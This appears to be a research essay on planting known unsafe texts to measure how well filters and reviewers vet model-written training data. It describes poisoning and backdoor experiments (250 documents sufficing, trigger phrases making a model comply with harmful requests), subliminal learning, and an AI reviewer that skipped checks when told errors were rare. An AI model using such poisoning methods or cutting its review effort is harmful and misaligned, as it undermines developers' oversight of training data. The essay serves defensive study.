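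In another part of the experiment, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught all 12 when the prompt gave the correct error rate, but only three when the prompt gave a rate of 3%. With the 3% prompt, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and it made none for 29 of the 40 drafts.

The reviewer missed these figures because it didn't look for them. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. The false rate changed how much it searched but not how it judged what it found. In contrast, people who expect few targets tend to stop searching sooner and also demand more evidence.

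Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. It still missed seven of the 12 wrong figures. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

As Lijo points out, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one model, which was given explicit costs in its prompt and mostly made the choices those costs favored. A person reading her thousandth harmless text isn't given such costs, and she may check less without deciding to.

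If a developer's prompt states that unsafe items are rare, an AI reviewer may skip checks that it would otherwise have made. The developer could detect this by planting unsafe items while using the same prompt as in ordinary work. But the reviewer might still catch planted items at a different rate from real ones. Lijo had planned to compare the planted errors with the drafting model's own mistakes, but the model made none in 140 briefs. The planted errors also varied in difficulty. When the reviewer was allowed between one and nine lookups, it caught 89% of the figures copied from another company, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of planted error.

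## How could planted items be used in vetting self-generated training data?

A developer could mix known unsafe examples into a set of model-written training data, vet the set as usual, and count how many of the planted examples the automatic filters and the reviewers stop. There is no published trial to follow, so the design below combines methods tested in other fields with steps supported only by reasoning.

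Current practice relies on small samples. Wu and colleagues audited 150 X-Coder tasks and found wrong solutions in 12.7% of them. The 95% interval is 8% to 19%, which corresponds to roughly 16,500 to 38,000 wrong solutions in the whole set of about 200,000.

Such a sample is too small to measure rare faults. If the team had also looked for unsafe examples and found none, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at 2%, or 4,000 unsafe examples. To lower that limit to one in 4,000, they would have to read 12,000 examples, find nothing unsafe and be sure they had missed nothing. The average solution takes nearly an hour to read at ordinary speed.

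### Why the number of unsafe examples matters

Experiments with deliberately poisoned data suggest that mixing unsafe examples with many safe ones offers little protection, so even one unsafe example in 4,000 may be too many.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. 100 documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

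The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught an open model from Meta to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

If a fixed number of unsafe examples is enough to cause harm, larger data sets need higher recall. In the earlier queue of 100,000 texts, 25 were unsafe, and a reviewer with 80% recall let five through. A set a hundred times larger with the same prevalence would contain 2,500 unsafe texts, and the same reviewer would let 500 through. To let fewer than 100 through, the developer would need recall above 96%.

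This arithmetic is a warning rather than a forecast, because all of the poisoned documents in an experiment taught the same behaviour. A model's accidental faults would be more varied, and a wrong dose on one page doesn't reinforce a security hole in another. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training. Still, a developer who knows only that recall is 80% can't tell whether five or 500 unsafe texts of one type got through, so an estimate of the number missed for each type is more useful.

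### Making the planted texts

The developer first needs a list of harms, with a written rule for each that two experts can check separately. For example, "a stranger could use this page to read other people's records" is specific enough, but "insecure code" is too vague.

Planted texts can come from three sources. Unsafe texts that reviewers caught in the past are real but tend to be easy to catch. Another AI model can write new unsafe texts cheaply and in any quantity, including types that nobody has caught yet, although reviewers may recognize them by their style. The developer can also change a safe text from the queue just enough to make it unsafe, for instance by removing the line of a login page's code that checks what a visitor has typed.

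*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) used small alterations like these to test whether AI models can judge research plans. A language model wrote faithful descriptions of experiments from published machine-learning papers, then planned a specific flaw for each and edited the description to introduce it. The typical description had about 1,050 words, and the typical edit changed about 20 words, or 2% of the text.

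Automatic checks then rejected a pair if the edit did not really change the experiment, if a reader could not detect the flaw from the text alone, or if odd wording revealed which version was altered. The pipeline could try to repair a rejected pair once before discarding it. This process produced 1,858 pairs.

Small alterations suit a queue of model-written text because they keep nearly all of the original wording, so the altered text matches the style of the rest of the queue. The developer can also use the safe original to check that reviewers respond to the harm and not the topic. But the harm in an altered text is always confined to one spot, whereas a real unsafe text may be harmful throughout. A library should therefore use all three sources and record each text's source, so that the developer can see whether recall differs between them.

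Ebadian and colleagues wanted a hard test, so they removed pairs that a group of models had judged correctly in both orders of presentation. A developer who did the same when vetting training data would underestimate recall.

### Checking that each planted text is unsafe

Experts may disagree about whether a planted text is harmful, a problem that doesn't arise with planted guns. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check 210 pairs of designs, each containing an original and a version with an intended flaw. One person checked each pair, first choosing the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then seeing the intended flaw and judging whether it was real and serious.

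They accepted 166 of the 210 pairs (79%). The sample deliberately included many pairs that the strongest models had got wrong. After correcting for this, the team estimated that 86% of the whole benchmark was valid (interval 81% to 91%). For most rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit had changed the method but not that it had clearly made the experiment worse.

An error rate of 14% is tolerable in a benchmark that compares models with each other, but it distorts a recall estimate. If a share v of the planted texts is truly unsafe, and a reviewer flags those at rate r and the rest at rate f, her score is

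vr + (1 − v)f

Suppose 86% of the planted texts are actually unsafe, and a reviewer catches 90% of unsafe texts and flags almost no safe ones. She would flag about 77% of the planted texts, so the developer would conclude that she misses 23% of unsafe texts when she actually misses 10%. Experts should therefore check every planted text, not just a sample, to confirm that it is unsafe. For 400 texts, with two experts each spending ten minutes per text, this takes about 130 hours.

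The experts should see the candidates mixed with unaltered texts, because someone who knows that every text on the list is meant to be unsafe may agree too readily. They also shouldn't judge how hard a text is to catch, because a 20-word change is easy to find with the original beside it, and a reviewer in a queue sees only the altered version. AI models have the same difficulty. Every model that Ebadian and colleagues tested was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when it scored designs one at a time than when it compared the two versions. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, gave the original a higher score than the altered version in 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

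### Four hundred planted texts

Suppose a developer has 200,000 model-written texts and plants 400 unsafe ones among them before running an automatic filter. The filter stops 320 of the planted texts. Reviewers then read a random quarter of everything that passed, which includes 20 planted texts, and catch 15 of those.

| What happened to the planted texts | Number |
|---|---|
| The filter stopped them | 320 |
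| Reviewers read them and caught them | 15 |
| Reviewers read them and missed them | 5 |
| They passed the filter and nobody read them | 60 |
| Total | 400 |

The whole pipeline stopped 335 of the 400 planted texts, an end-to-end recall of 84%. Reviewers caught 15 of the 20 planted texts they read, a recall of 75%, with an interval of about 53% to 89%. Those 15 were only 19% of the 80 planted texts that passed the filter.

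A developer who published only the 84% would hide how little the reviewers contributed. The 19%, on its own, would make them look careless, when the main reason for it is that nobody read three-quarters of the texts. *Coverage*, the share of the filtered texts that people read, links the figures. If the filter stops a share s, coverage is c and the reviewers' recall is r, then

end-to-end recall = s + (1 − s)cr

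The formula also shows which improvement would help most.

| Change | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Reviewers catch everything they read | 85% |
| Reviewers read half of the texts | 88% |
| The filter stops 90% | 92% |
| Reviewers read all of the texts | 95% |

With coverage at a quarter, even perfect reviewers would add only one percentage point. A better filter would help more, but the 92% figure is optimistic because it depends on reviewers still catching 75% of what remains, and the texts that a better filter lets through would probably be harder to recognize.

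Coverage could be much lower than a quarter in practice. X-Coder's solutions contain 3.25 billion tokens, so reading a quarter of them would take more than 40,000 hours, or over 20 years of one person's working time. At 1% coverage, the reviewers in the example would raise end-to-end recall from 80% to 80.15%.

Reviewers can contribute more than this suggests if the developer acts on what they find. Wu and colleagues' audit led to a new filter for the whole set, and a reviewer who catches one unsafe text of a new type could similarly prompt a search for others among the unread texts. But if developers tune a filter on the planted texts, they need new planted texts to measure it, because the filter may have learned to recognize only the old ones.

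The developer can also use the end-to-end figure to estimate how many real unsafe texts got through. If the pipeline stopped 1,000 real unsafe texts of one type, then by the formula for missed items about 194 others got through. That is between the 100 documents that failed to poison the models and the 250 that succeeded. To use the formula, the developer must have people check a sample of the texts that the filter stopped, to estimate how many were really unsafe.

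All of this assumes that reviewers read a random quarter of the texts. If software picks the most suspicious texts for them, they should see more than a quarter of the unsafe ones. The planted texts will measure that share too, but only if the software rates them about as suspicious as real unsafe texts.

### Planting after the filter

Twenty planted texts are too few for a good estimate of the reviewers' recall. Each text planted before the filter has a 5% chance of reaching a reviewer (20% pass the filter, and reviewers read a quarter of those). The developer would have to plant 2,000 texts for reviewers to see 100.

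Putting 100 extra planted texts straight into the reviewers' queue takes much less effort. If reviewers caught 75 of them, the interval for their recall would narrow to 66% to 82%. But these texts don't measure the filter or coverage, so the developer needs to plant texts both before the filter and in the queue, and score the two sets separately.

Texts planted after the filter must resemble the unsafe texts that it lets through. Suppose 250 of the 400 original texts were blatant and 150 were subtle, and the filter stopped 245 of the blatant texts and 75 of the subtle ones. Most of the original texts were blatant, but 75 of the 80 that got through were subtle.

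| | Blatant | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Planted before the filter | 250 | 150 |
| Passed the filter | 5 | 75 |
| Reviewers' recall | 98% | 73% |

The reviewers' recall is about 75% on the texts that pass the filter. If the developer planted another 100 texts with the original mix directly in the reviewers' queue, measured recall would be about 89%.

X-Coder gives a small example of how filtering by tests can remove one kind of cheating. Wu and colleagues inspected 700 of the trained model's attempts at benchmark problems and found 60 that tried to cheat, nearly all by writing the sample answers into the program. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test. The one that passed also contained a correct general method, so the copied answers made no difference. A planted program that only copied answers would therefore be a poor test of reviewers who see only programs that have passed hidden tests.

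A simple precaution is to run every candidate through the filter and add only those that pass to the review queue. This guarantees that the planted texts could have reached a reviewer, but they may still differ from the real unsafe texts that do.

### How many to plant, and when to tell reviewers

The planted texts in this example measure the reviewers' recall but are too rare to do much to keep them alert. If the filter removes few of the 200,000 texts, reviewers read about 50,000, of which 20, or one in 2,500, are planted. To match the airports' rate of about 3%, the developer would have to put roughly 1,500 planted texts into the reviewers' queue.

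Feedback is easier to time than at an airport, because nobody has to act on a text straight away. The developer can tell reviewers which planted texts they missed once the whole batch is finished, before anyone trains a model on it. Once reviewers have seen the answers, the developer should stop measuring recall with those texts and use them only to train reviewers.

### Keeping the list secret

Forensic laboratories have shown that an organisation can hide test cases from its own experts. In most laboratories, analysts know when they are taking a proficiency test. Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) described a programme in which analysts in five sections did not know whether they were working on a real case or a test. The centre's Quality Division made the test cases and knew the expected answers. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019) reported in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control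 Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the division submitted 973 test cases from 2015 to 2018. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognized 51 as tests.

That is a recognition rate of 5% to 6%, although some analysts may have had suspicions they didn't report. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* attributes the programme's feasibility partly to the laboratory's case managers, who act as intermediaries between the people requesting tests and the analysts. It describes a case manager system as necessary for blind testing.

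A developer could copy this separation. A small team that neither reviews texts nor manages the reviewers would make and insert the planted texts. It would also keep the register, recording each text's wording and type, the experts' verdicts, where it was inserted, and what the filter and the reviewers did with it. Software would deliver planted and ordinary texts in the same way, with no difference in file names, dates or order. The laboratory's success supports the idea, but its analysts work on individual cases, and a reviewer who reads thousands of texts has more chances to notice a pattern in the planted ones.

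### Getting every planted text out again

A planted unsafe text can do harm if it stays in the training set, unlike an airport's fictional knife, which is never in the passenger's bag. In the example, 65 planted texts escaped both the filter and the reviewers, and a careless developer would train on them. If the removal step failed altogether, all 400 could go into training, which is more than the 250 that poisoned the models in Souly and colleagues' study.

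Even a handful of planted items left in the data by mistake may matter in fine-tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten examples were enough to undo a model's refusals. If planted texts contain hidden triggers, the developer should use many different trigger phrases, so that any texts left behind don't all teach the same response.

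The safest way to keep planted texts out of the training set is to add them only to a copy of the data. The developer vets the copy, lists the ordinary texts that passed, and builds the training set by taking those texts from the original, which contains no planted texts.

Working on a copy also prevents planted items from contaminating other examples. In X-Coder's pipeline, a planted faulty solution would count in the vote that determines the correct test outputs, and deleting it later wouldn't undo its effect. Similarly, if a model writes new examples based on a planted one, those examples will remain after the planted one is deleted. Planted texts should enter after the last step in which the pipeline uses some examples to produce or label others.

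The developer should still search the finished set for every planted text, including lightly edited versions, in case someone exported the wrong copy. Ebadian and colleagues put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in their released files so that developers can detect whether the benchmark has leaked into training data. A planted text can't show one to reviewers, because they would soon learn to look for it. The developer can store it in a field that reviewers don't see, but other software may strip that field, so the search has to cover the wording as well. To test the search, the developer could hide a few harmless, distinctive texts in the finished set, check that the search finds them, and delete them.

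### Disputed harm and tired reviewers

When people disagree about what counts as unsafe, a reviewer may score low because she applies a different standard, not because she overlooked anything. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people moderated 100 comments for a fictional news site. Half of the comments were hate speech according to an existing data set. Participants who saw the original wording removed 62% of the hateful comments on average, but individuals ranged from 5% to 98%. The comments were short and hate speech was common, so haste and rarity can hardly explain a recall of 5%. Some participants must have had a very different standard for hate speech from the people who labelled the data.

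A developer can reduce this problem by planting only texts that every expert considers unsafe. But those are the clearest cases, so the resulting score won't apply to borderline ones. For borderline texts, it makes more sense to measure how often reviewers agree with each other and with the experts, and to rewrite the rules where they disagree.

Planting also exposes reviewers to more harmful text. Park and colleagues measured mood and fatigue before and after a moderation task that took most people less than half an hour, and both got worse in every group. Hiding the targets of the abuse or softening its language made the comments seem less hateful, but did not measurably protect mood or significantly change recall. The groups with softened language also took about 40% longer. No group read only harmless comments, so part of the decline may come from the tedium of moderating.

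Twenty extra texts among 50,000 would add almost nothing to this burden, but 1,500 might add a lot. A developer who wants to plant many items to keep reviewers alert could use mostly insecure code and wrong doses, which are unlikely to upset anyone, and save graphic material for measurement.

### New models and related models

A new model can suddenly start making a new kind of mistake, whereas the contents of airport bags change slowly. Wu and colleagues, for example, noticed the copied answers in the later stages of reinforcement learning. A library of planted items built from the previous model's faults would measure recall only on those faults. Before each new model's data goes to reviewers, specialists should read a sample of its unfiltered output and add any new types of fault to the library.

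It is also hard to choose which model should write the planted texts. Their style may stand out if they come from a different model than the rest of the queue. Texts from a closely related model will blend in, but a filter built on the same family of models may miss the same problems those models miss. X-Coder offers some evidence that related models make the same errors. Majority voting over four solutions from one model gave the right test output 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.6% for two solutions from that model and two from another family.

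A developer could have models from several families write planted texts of the same type and compare the filter's recall on each group. If the filter stops 95% of the texts from one family and 70% from the family that wrote the queue, the 70% figure is the better guide to its recall on the queue. This idea extrapolates from a result about wrong test outputs, and it isn't known whether a filter's recall varies this much between families on unsafe text.

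### When no single text is unsafe

Planted texts can't measure a harm that exists only in the data set as a whole. The clearest case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers instruct a model to love cats, have it continue sequences of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything except numbers. A second model, trained only on the remaining sequences, then sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

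A reviewer with perfect recall on planted texts would correctly pass every one of those sequences, because none of them is unsafe. Her recall would still be 100% if the trait were dangerous instead of harmless, so item-by-item recall provides no information about this route.

It is uncertain how much the route matters in practice. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of adjusting all of its parameters. The effect faded if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a model answered "wolf" 50% of the time when its instructions matched those used in training and at most 20% of the time when they didn't, compared with about 9% before training.

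These experiments used small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not investigate why, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Egler and colleagues consider subliminal learning a less likely method for an outside attacker, because the attacker may need a misaligned model with the same architecture as the target. A model that writes training data for itself or a close successor could meet that condition without an attacker.

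To detect such traits, a developer has to examine the whole set or the model trained on it. Egler and colleagues tested an AI auditor on eight harmful fine-tuning jobs, including one based on subliminal learning, and five harmless ones. Each example in the harmful sets looked harmless by itself. The auditor detected 23% of the harmful jobs from the data alone, and 56% when it could also question the model before and after training and run safety tests.

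This applies the planting method to whole data sets, with known harmful sets among harmless ones, and it could also test human auditors. However, the 56% detection rate depends heavily on the alarm threshold. Egler and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%, or one false alarm in their 100 audits of harmless jobs. With no false alarms allowed, the same auditor detected only 6% of the harmful jobs, while a version with fewer tools detected 45%.
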